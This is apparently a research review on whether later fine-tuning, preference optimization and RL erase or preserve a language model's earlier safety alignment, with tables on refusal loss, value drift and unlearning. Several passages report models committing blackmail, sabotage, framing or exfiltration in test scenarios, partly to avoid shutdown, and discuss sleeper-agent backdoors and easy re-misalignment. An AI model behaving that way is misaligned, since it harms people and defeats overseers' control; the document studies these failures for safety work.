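*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* varies gradient size within a single dataset, Dolly. It calculates how large a gradient each example produces in an aligned model before any fine-tuning. It then fine-tunes copies of the model on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

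| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random examples | Gradients near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1 | 18.4 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The examples with the largest gradients weakened safety the most and contained the least text. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. At those averages, about 35,000 tokens of answers weakened safety more than about 164,000 tokens from the same dataset, which is good evidence that the amount of later data does not decide the outcome.

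The short answers also make it harder to tell whether gradient size itself weakens refusals. Many of these examples ask for a category or a brief fact, and an aligned model would normally give a longer reply. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, a large gradient is partly due to the answer being short. Training on short answers might weaken refusals by teaching the model to answer immediately, regardless of the size of the updates.

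The researchers interpret the damage as elasticity acting through particular examples. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left Qwen2.5-7B closer to the pretrained model than training on the middle group did, with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18, and farther from the aligned model. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. However, the individual gradients pointed only weakly back toward the pretrained parameters. In the final layer, the correlation between a gradient's size and how closely it pointed in that direction was between 0.18 and 0.41 for the components they highlight, and in the middle layers there was no correlation.

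They then used this finding to build a training method that discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch and keeps the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers across these stages. One alternative method penalized KL divergence from the aligned model.

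| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Random examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved the most safety but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with the middle group. Random selection helped less than selection by gradient, so training on fewer examples explains only part of the improvement. The KL penalty's weak effect is surprising if safety depends on distance from the aligned model. The penalty may have limited changes to the model's predictions on the new tasks but not to its answers to harmful requests.

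The researchers also tried gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set length. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and they conclude that the damage depends on which examples the model sees, not only on the size of the updates. This test is weaker than it looks because they used AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform rescaling of the gradients. Clipping may therefore hardly have changed how far the parameters moved.

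### Tracking the parameters during training

Gradients measured before fine-tuning don't show where the parameters end up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, therefore followed the parameters throughout training. They defined a danger direction that leads from the starting model to a copy fine-tuned on unsafe answers, and a safety direction that leads to a copy given further preference optimization for safety. At each step $t$ they measured how far the model had moved along a direction $V$:

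$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the model's parameters drifted steadily from their starting values along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. A drift of about 6 units lowered the model's safety score only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell to below 1.

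The one-parameter model behaves similarly. After half of the 18 compliance examples needed to undo $z = 8$, it still refuses about 97% of the time, and nearly all of the drop to 50% comes in the second half. Behavior can therefore seem to collapse suddenly even when the parameters change steadily. A developer who tested a model early in fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that the new data was safe.

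All six combinations of three models and two datasets showed the drift, though Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. Increasing the Alpaca data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples increased the distance Qwen3-8B moved only from roughly 8 units to 12, but its final safety score was -0.3 instead of 3.8. A modest increase in distance had a large effect on safety once the model had moved far.

The "danger direction" may not be specific to danger. Wang and colleagues produced it by SFT on answers that comply with requests, and most answers in Dolly and Alpaca do too, so some of the shared movement could reflect SFT or general compliance. They produced the safety direction by DPO, which may explain why ordinary SFT hardly moved the model along it. A third direction, produced by SFT on harmless answers of another kind, would show how specific the drift is.

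Their test of individual examples gives better evidence that direction matters. They scaled all updates to the same length and scored each example by whether its update pointed more toward the danger direction than the safety direction. They then trained Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, sorted by score. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell steadily from 71.3% for the highest-scoring group to 2.6% for the lowest.

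Without the scaling, the scores mixed size with direction and were much less predictive. The highest-scoring group then produced a rate of 13.1%, compared with 41.3% for the middle group. Wang and colleagues found that short answers scored high because their gradients were large, even when they did little damage. This is hard to reconcile with the results on gradient size, where the group with short answers did the most damage. A large gradient is probably a useful warning sign only when it also points in a harmful direction.

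### When small steps may not be enough

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. This is surprising if the direction of an update matters, because a random update to billions of parameters would have almost no component along the few directions that affect refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation.

Their theory measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how quickly the model's answer probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction. For a small move $\Delta\theta$ from a well-aligned model, the loss of a safety skill is approximately

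$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

If $F$ is large in only a few directions, moving the parameters along the others has little effect. Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can start in a harmless direction and then turn toward a sensitive one, because the gradient changes as the parameters move.

An invented case with two parameters shows how training for sales can reduce honesty. Let $x$ be the bicycle model's sales skill and $z$ its distance from honest behavior, both starting at 0, and let the sales loss be $-x - 0.1xz$. At first the gradient has no component along $z$, so training improves only sales skill. But once $x$ has grown, raising $z$ also lowers the sales loss. After a training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps), $x$ is about $t$ and $z$ is about $0.05t^2$. If the honesty loss is $z^2/2$, it is about 0.001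 at $t = 1$ and 0.32 at $t = 4$.

If $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends toward sensitive directions, the loss of safety early in training is at least about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$, where $t$ is training time. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The theorem already assumes infinitely small steps, so smaller steps alone can't prevent the drift, and the model just needs more of them to travel the same distance.

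The theory is plausible, but its claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable" applies only when the path bends in this way. The paper does not measure the bending in a real model because the calculation takes too much computation, and the bound covers only an initial period of unknown length. A loss that grows with $t^4$ also starts very slowly. The paper cites refusals dropping sharply within five gradient steps as a case the law explains, but an update that points toward a sensitive direction from the start would explain such a quick drop at least as well.

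Springer, Lee and colleagues measured how far completed fine-tuning had moved two small models along sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this overlap score was mostly higher for harmful data and narrow bad advice than for ordinary tasks, but it did not clearly single out a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had identified as risky. It also did not track harmfulness in models trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Springer, Lee and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but it uses the parameter changes from fine-tuning, so a developer would have to train the model first.

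It is also uncertain whether safety has directions of its own. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, as its title indicates, disputes that researchers can separate safety from general learning in this way. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, instead relate the decline in safety to how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap, and the shape of the alignment loss around the model.

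### Limiting the updates

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether models stay safe if fine-tuning avoids harmful directions at the start. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those from unsafe training data, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar. The models still answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on 100 random examples. When the examples were ranked by a second method, the version with the most safety training answered 70.6% of harmful requests after training on the supposedly safer examples, compared with 63.4% after training on random ones. The initial direction affected how much safety the models lost, but avoiding the worst examples did not keep them safe.

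Guo and colleagues also used Fisher information to locate the change. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals to one set of parameters in the last layer had increased 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions. This suggests that small changes near the model's output can have an unusually large effect on refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, however, reports that fine-tuned models preserve the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content. The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns the probability of refusals and the second concerns the loss on harmful text.

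In another experiment, Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with a method that steers training toward flat regions, where small parameter changes hardly affect the loss. They also varied the amount of earlier safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Before this fine-tuning, the rate was 6.2% for the standard model and 0% for the two versions with extra safety training.

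| Extra safety examples | Alpaca examples | Full fine-tuning | Flat-region method | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 |
| None | 5,000 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 44.8 |
| 256 | 100 | 85.7 | 77.6 | 24.5 |
| 256 | 5,000 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 67.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 |

LoRA preserved far more safety after 100 examples, even though its learning rate was four times as high. Learning rates therefore can't be used to compare how far models move unless the training method is the same. After 5,000 examples, LoRA's advantage was much smaller, as one would expect if small updates add up.

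The rows with extra safety training are relevant to the rebound claim. In all four combinations of model and dataset, full fine-tuning on 100 examples did less damage to the version with 10,000 safety examples than to the version with 256. This matches the one-parameter model, in which deeper training takes longer to undo. But the version with 256 safety examples always ended up less safe than the standard model, so a small amount of extra safety training seems to have made the models more fragile.

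The large updates of full fine-tuning damaged much more than refusals. The standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The figures for full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples therefore come from a model that had lost most of its measured knowledge. LoRA preserved nearly all of that knowledge, with scores of 68.2% after 100 examples and 65.3% after 5,000, but it still raised the standard model's rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 44.8%.

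## Whether the kind of later training decides

Guo and colleagues compared models that had all been trained with SFT, which teaches a model to imitate someone else's answers. Preference optimization and RL have a different target, and they may differ from SFT in how well they override what a model learned before. The bicycle firm could have its model imitate sellers who exaggerate (SFT), train it on pairs in which the exaggerated answer is preferred to the plain one (preference optimization), or let it write its own sales talk and reward whatever closes a sale (RL). SFT can teach the model an answer it would almost never have written, whereas RL can only strengthen answers it already writes at least occasionally.

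### Tracking opinions through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families (3 to 8 billion parameters) through SFT and then preference training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They defined drift as the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage.

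SFT moved these averages early, and often by a lot. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions.

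Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three methods: DPO, SimPO and PPO. SimPO also learns from pairs but, unlike DPO, needs no frozen copy of the model. PPO is an RL method in which the reward comes from a model trained on the pairs, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the SFT model. With two standard collections of pairs, they report minimal or no drift.

Their figures are less uniform than that. After training on UltraFeedback, one of the collections, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13. But on climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, about 50% and 70% of the 0.38 that they present as a large effect of SFT.

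### Pairs with opposite opinions

Preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets usually differ in length, tone or style, and seldom in opinion. The small drift could therefore come from the data rather than the methods. To separate these two explanations, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting answers labeled as preferred and one with the opposing answers labeled as preferred.

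When the preference pairs favored support for immigration, PPO left Llama-3-3B's support unchanged, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and DPO raised it by 0.53. When the pairs favored opposition, PPO lowered support by 0.02. The kind of training therefore matters a great deal even when the pairs are the same. DPO's shift was also larger than the one from SFT on WildChat, so preference optimization is not inherently weaker than SFT.

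DPO was less effective in the other direction, making opposition more common but not dominant. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to DPO's gradient being strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. That can't be the whole reason, because the model and its frozen copy are identical when DPO starts, so the loss at first weights every pair equally.

A simpler explanation is that equal changes in log-odds can produce unequal changes in probability. Suppose DPO raises the log-odds of whichever stance it favors by 2.5. A stance that starts at 30% rises to 84%, while one that starts at 5% rises only to 39%. The earlier training still affects the result, even though it did nothing to weaken the later training.

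Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's lack of effect to its KL penalty. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{SFT}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training should multiply its odds against the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 if $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 if $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty therefore restrains change without preventing it, and a smaller $\beta$ did produce larger drifts in the tests. PPO's reliance on the model's own answers could also matter, since a model that rarely opposes immigration produces few opposing answers to reward. But this wouldn't explain why support failed to rise, because the model already expressed support often.

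### Olmo 3 and Gemini

In a full pipeline, preference optimization can reverse part of what SFT did. Researchers scored the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two values, and ranked 265 values at every stage. The ranking changed most during the final round of SFT and during DPO, and least during RL. SFT moved values associated with refusing dangerous requests up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again. DPO's peak learning rate was 80 times lower than SFT's, so its effect does not depend on large steps. The RL stage used only tasks with checkable answers, which put little pressure on the model's values.

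The same researchers trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 on pairs of answers meant to teach harmlessness, and it became less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but still much less safe than what the model would have written itself. Knowing which answer is labeled better is therefore not enough to predict whether training on the pair will make a particular model better or worse.

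They also tried to predict changes in values from the training data alone. For each dataset, they measured how closely its examples resembled answers that express a given value, using either the model's internal activity or a separate text-embedding model. The predictions were mostly better than chance, but many values rise and fall with the tendency to refuse, so much of the success may come from predicting that tendency. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive.

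Gemini looks more like Bhatia and colleagues' models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only Gemini's usual SFT after pretraining. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production versions scored very similarly.

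This is useful evidence because the models are commercial, but it does not show that RL cannot change such traits. One reader objected that Google's safety RL may be weak. Another asked how the pretrained models score without SFT. The comparison leaves this out, so some of the traits may come from pretraining. Google DeepMind attributes the traits to pretraining and SFT together and does not extend the result to other model families.

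SFT can also pass on traits that developers did not choose. A follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), reports that removing undesirable examples from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. It traces Gemini's confusion about dates and its blackmail in one contrived scenario largely to the model that wrote the SFT answers.

### Why RL may forget less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL disturbs earlier learning less than SFT because it trains a model on its own outputs. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, by SFT or by GRPO, an RL method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at equal skill on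 the new task. Scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts. To test many possible predictors with little compute, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network trained to recognize digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while three measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. If this holds for alignment, the size of an update matters mainly through its effect on the model's answers.

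Further tests suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the small network's original predictions, and the network forgot even less after SFT on those labels than after RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did as well as RL. On the chemistry task, imitating only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while SimPO on answers from outside the model forgot about as much as SFT.

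Their theorem says that, under certain conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully rewarded solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, this solution drops the unrewarded answers and keeps the others in their original proportions:

$$\pi^\dagger(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,R(y')}, \qquad D_{KL}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\,R(y)$$

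Suppose the bicycle model answers a question about range with a plain figure 60% of the time, an honest figure plus a good argument for buying 30% of the time, and an inflated figure 10% of the time. If only the last two close the sale, RL should end with 75% honest arguments and 25% inflated figures, at a divergence of 0.92. SFT on inflated figures alone would lead to 100% inflated figures, at a divergence of 2.30.

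RL preserves more honesty here, but it still makes exaggeration two and a half times as common. If only the inflated figure led to a sale, the nearest fully rewarded solution would be to exaggerate every time, and RL would produce the same behavior as SFT. Under the theorem, RL preserves earlier behavior only when that behavior can earn the reward.

The theorem also uses the opposite direction of divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well in the small network (93% and 96%). A larger gap is that the older benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and skills that did not conflict with the new rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether a model kept refusing harmful requests or kept a value its developer had trained into it.

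### Compassion after SFT and RL

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested such a value and found that RL eroded it more than SFT did. They began with a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They trained copies of it with SFT or RL (GRPO), on either general helpfulness or programming. During RL, reward models trained on human preferences scored the answers. The table gives the average percentage scores on 30 English questions about animals and on a test of moral reasoning in English, Malay and Hindi.

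| Later training | Examples | Compassion for animals | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.2 | not run |
| SFT, helpfulness | 5,000 | 35.7 | 52.3 |
| SFT, programming | 5,000 | 65.2 | 51.2 |
| RL, helpfulness | 1,500 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| RL, programming | 1,500 | 30.3 | 25.9 |

The two programming rows compare SFT with RL better because their prompts come from the same collection. RL halved the compassion score with less than a third as many examples as SFT, despite a KL penalty. Seawell and colleagues attribute this to RL changing a model more per example.

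This counts against any general claim that RL preserves earlier behavior, but it is not a clean test of the theory. Seawell and colleagues did not measure KL divergence or compare models that had learned their new task equally well. The RL models also scored only about half as high as the SFT models on moral reasoning, so they may have become worse at answering questions of any kind. If the reward models gave higher scores to answers that left out animal welfare, the theory would predict a loss of compassion.

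The subject of the later data mattered about as much as the method. Seawell and colleagues found that SFT on helpfulness data (Dolly) left the model 29.5 points less compassionate than SFT on programming data. They suggest that training on helpfulness data uses the same internal representations as the compassionate values, while training on programming data mostly uses others. All the later training was in English, but the gap also appeared on 84 questions in other languages, where the model scored 22.9% after helpfulness training and 48.6% after programming training.

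Part of this gap probably reflects the general quality of the answers. On the benchmark's control questions, the score was 56% before later training, 22% after SFT on Dolly and 78% after SFT on programming. When a farmer asked how to manage wild horses, the Dolly-trained model gave a few sentences about culling and fencing. The programming-trained model gave a longer list that included fertility control, relocation and the difficulty of humane killing. A longer answer has more room to mention welfare, regardless of the model's values.

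Seawell and colleagues also conclude that helpfulness training damages moral reasoning in English, where the programming model led by 71.9% to 46.4%. In their three-language run, which includes the same 67 English questions, the lead was only 2.8 points and not statistically significant. The larger lead is too unstable to support their conclusion.

RL weakened earlier influences in other experiments too. The charter documents affected the choice of ships' crews less after RL than after SFT, and RL on reasoning tasks changed the chat and agentic scores of OpenAI's model more than its midtraining documents did. These cases and the Olmo 3 result are compatible if the effect of RL depends on which answers the reward favors, and RL has no fixed tendency to preserve or override earlier influences.

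### Training a model on reasons

The content of the answers can matter as much within a single kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something seriously wrong to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The tests used fictional situations that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time on average.

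Kutasov and colleagues first had the model respond to similar temptations, kept about 10,000 responses in which it resisted, and used them for SFT. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training. These responses discussed the model's ethical reasons for resisting, and after training on them the rate fell to about 3%.

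They conclude that training on reasons teaches a model more than training on correct actions alone. The theory in *RL's Razor* suggests an additional explanation. Training a model on only its own acceptable answers is the small step the theorem describes. A model that already resists 78% of the time has to move by a divergence of only 0.25 to resist every time on the same prompts. With the added instruction, the model wrote answers it was less likely to write otherwise, so training on them probably moved the model further. Training on equally unlikely answers without ethical reasons would show how much the reasons themselves contribute.

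Training on examples less like the test worked better still. In the "difficult advice" dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Three million tokens of this data lowered the rate to roughly 1%, about as low as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resisted temptation. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

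They trace the original misbehavior mainly to pretraining. Claude 4's alignment training consisted mostly of conversations and included no agentic tasks, so they think the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI wasn't named Claude. Training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, before a small amount of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

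To see whether gains in alignment last, Anthropic ran RL on four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, and then one had general SFT, one had SFT on harmlessness and one had SFT on questions about the model's own values. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, the versions that were better aligned before RL stayed better aligned throughout it.

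This is good evidence that RL doesn't have to erase earlier alignment. But the RL tasks rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would probably not stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks encouraged cheating. To test whether the effects of the constitution documents can survive conflicting RL, someone would have to use RL that rewards breaking the constitution's rules.

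Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey first cites more recent experience, including Claude models' attacks on real people and computer systems. The two Anthropic accounts agree on the limits of training on close copies of a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from such examples and almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from those examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. The accounts differ on how widely the newer methods are likely to work, and success on a few fictional temptations and one family of audits is too narrow a basis for expecting them to work everywhere.

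## Whether the earlier signal is erased or only covered

If the bicycle model exaggerates to every customer, the sales training has prevailed, judging by its answers, but the honesty training may still have left something in its parameters. A developer who wants to restore the honesty might need only a few honest examples if the sales training covered it, but would have to teach it from the beginning if the sales training erased it. Unwanted behavior can also be covered rather than erased, so a model whose developer has repaired its emergent misalignment might relapse after a little bad data.

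### What would count as erasure

The clearest definitions come from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of certain training data on the parameters, from suppression, which changes only the outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between them, where the data still influence the model's internal activity, but less than before. It uses "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data.

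Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948 but could as easily have been 1949. Let $Y$ be the year in the training data, $\theta$ the parameters after training, and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. Unlearning fully removes the information only if

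$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, nobody could work out from the final parameters which year the model had learned.

The definition also applies to training stages. Suppose a developer trains one copy of the bicycle model to be honest and another to flatter, then gives both the same sales training. The sales training has erased the difference only if nobody could tell from the parameters which copy was which. Hardly any stage will meet this standard, because a stage usually changes the parameters only slightly. In practice, researchers ask how much of the earlier signal remains and whether it can still affect the model's behavior.

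Behavioral tests alone can't show whether later training erased an earlier signal or only covered it. They cover a limited number of prompts, and a model that exaggerates on all of them might be honest on one that nobody tried. Very different distributions of answers can also produce the same score.

### Facts that come back without reteaching

Another approach is to train the model again and see what returns. The speed of relearning is hard to interpret on its own because, as Deeb and Roger point out, there is usually no baseline. A model that recovers in 50 steps may have kept the old knowledge, or it may just have learned it again quickly.

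*UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compares unlearned models with a baseline retrained without the data in question, giving both the same relearning examples. The unlearned models regained less than the baseline on handwritten digits, but every one of them regained more on celebrity faces. The models' outputs immediately after unlearning did not predict how well they would resist relearning.

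Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by using facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, where knowing some doesn't help a model guess the others. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 of the facts, and tested it on 157 others. Since the retraining did not teach the tested facts, any that the model recovered must still have been in its parameters.

On facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because some correct answers are guesses. If the original model scored 80% on a four-option test, a retrained model at 88% of that accuracy would score about 70%. Its lead over the 25% expected from guessing would be roughly 83% of the original's. Even so, most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

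Their results also suggest that unlearning is more robust for facts a model learned in extra fine-tuning than for facts from pretraining, which supports the idea that knowledge from pretraining is especially hard to erase. Ordinary alignment training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so it probably leaves what a model learned from stories about deceptive machines largely intact. It is harder to test whether a tendency to deceive also survives, because a tendency doesn't divide neatly into independent facts.

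*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests image classifiers without retraining them. It inserts the original model's internal features for a forgotten class into the unlearned model, then checks whether the unlearned model recognizes the class again. If it does, its later layers can still use those features. But the features come from the original model, so this is weaker evidence that the unlearned model could still produce them itself.

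### Training a behavior in, out and in again

For alignment, the most direct evidence that the earlier signal is only covered comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that a behavior returns faster the longer a model originally trained on it. They trained models on data teaching one behavior for 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps, then on data teaching the opposite behavior, then on the first kind of data again.

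Huang and colleagues wanted the third stage to start from equal scores, so they measured the score every 128 steps during the second stage to find roughly where it returned to its original level, then measured it at every step in that interval. For safety and sentiment, they accepted a checkpoint only if its score was within half a percentage point of that level.

The pattern held for safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and the bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. The comparison also partly solves the baseline problem, because all the models trained on the same kinds of data in the same order and differed mainly in the length of the first stage.

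The result for emergent misalignment is the least certain, because its test had only 44 prompts and allowed a mismatch of up to 3 points. If the result holds, repairing a misaligned model with harmless examples leaves it easy to misalign again. Huang and colleagues warn that a few steps of malicious fine-tuning could be enough.

To see what the score had missed, they measured the average per-token log-probability that the matched checkpoints gave to the first-stage data. The table shows results from one seed for Gemma-2-2B. Values closer to zero mean higher probability. The "no training" column is for a model that went through neither stage.

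| First-stage data | No training | 128 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable film reviews | -3.000 | -2.893 | -2.874 |
| Unfavorable film reviews | -3.038 | -2.921 | -2.903 |
| Safe answers | -1.376 | -1.152 | -1.041 |
| Bad advice | -2.318 | -2.080 | -2.131 |

For favorable reviews, the rise from -3.000 to -2.874 makes a typical token about 13% more likely. This probably overstates what remains of the first stage, because the second stage also used film reviews and would have made reviews of any kind more predictable. Comparing 128 steps with 1,024 avoids most of this problem and gives a difference of only 0.019, or about 2% per token. For safe answers, the same comparison gives 0.111, or about 12%.

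Small differences per token add up over a text, so a difference of 0.019 makes a particular 100-token review nearly seven times as likely. The film-review and safety results followed the same pattern in all three seeds, while the bad-advice results were noisier.

These figures also complicate the elasticity view. Measured by log-probability, which is closely related to the compression rate that Ji and colleagues use, the models had not fully returned to their earlier state, even though their scores had. Huang and colleagues say the result is compatible with a pull toward pretraining, but that this pull alone can't explain why the remainder grows with the length of the first stage.

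Their explanation is that a score measures how often a model gives aligned answers but not which ones it gives. Suppose the bicycle model originally gives honest answers half the time and inflated answers the other half, each spread evenly over ten wordings. Honesty training favors one of the honest wordings. Sales training then brings the honest share back to 50%, but the favored wording now makes up half of the honest answers instead of a tenth.

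Both versions would score the same on an honesty test. If the developer then trained each on the favored wording, the simplest formula predicts that honesty would rise about four times as fast in the second version, because the new examples resemble what that version already says when it is honest.

The experiment's second stage stopped as soon as the score returned to its original level, so longer reversal might have removed more of what remained. The log-probabilities were also measured on data the models had trained on, so part of the increase may reflect memory of particular texts. Retraining the models on safe answers about some subjects and testing them on others, as Deeb and Roger did with facts, would show whether the general behavior had survived.

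### Wash-out and replay

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes an early case of trained-in behavior outlasting safety training. Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, meaning misbehavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. But Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that smaller models of this kind can forget the backdoor during training that doesn't target it.

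Researchers use the term wash-out for this kind of loss, in which later training on unrelated, harmless data erodes a deliberately trained behavior. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether wash-out also affects alignment training. They used two public versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on answers reflecting a philosophy of impermanence, in an attempt to reduce self-interested behavior. One version had only SFT on these answers, while the other had midtraining on documents about the philosophy before SFT.

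Both versions were then trained on Qwen's own answers to generic questions. The philosophy's effect was measured by the average rate of murder and exfiltration (secretly copying files out of a system) in fictional scenarios. At its worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the midtrained version. If the original model misbehaved 45% of the time and the earlier training had lowered that to 5%, these losses would raise the rate to about 40% for the SFT-only version and 21% for the midtrained one.

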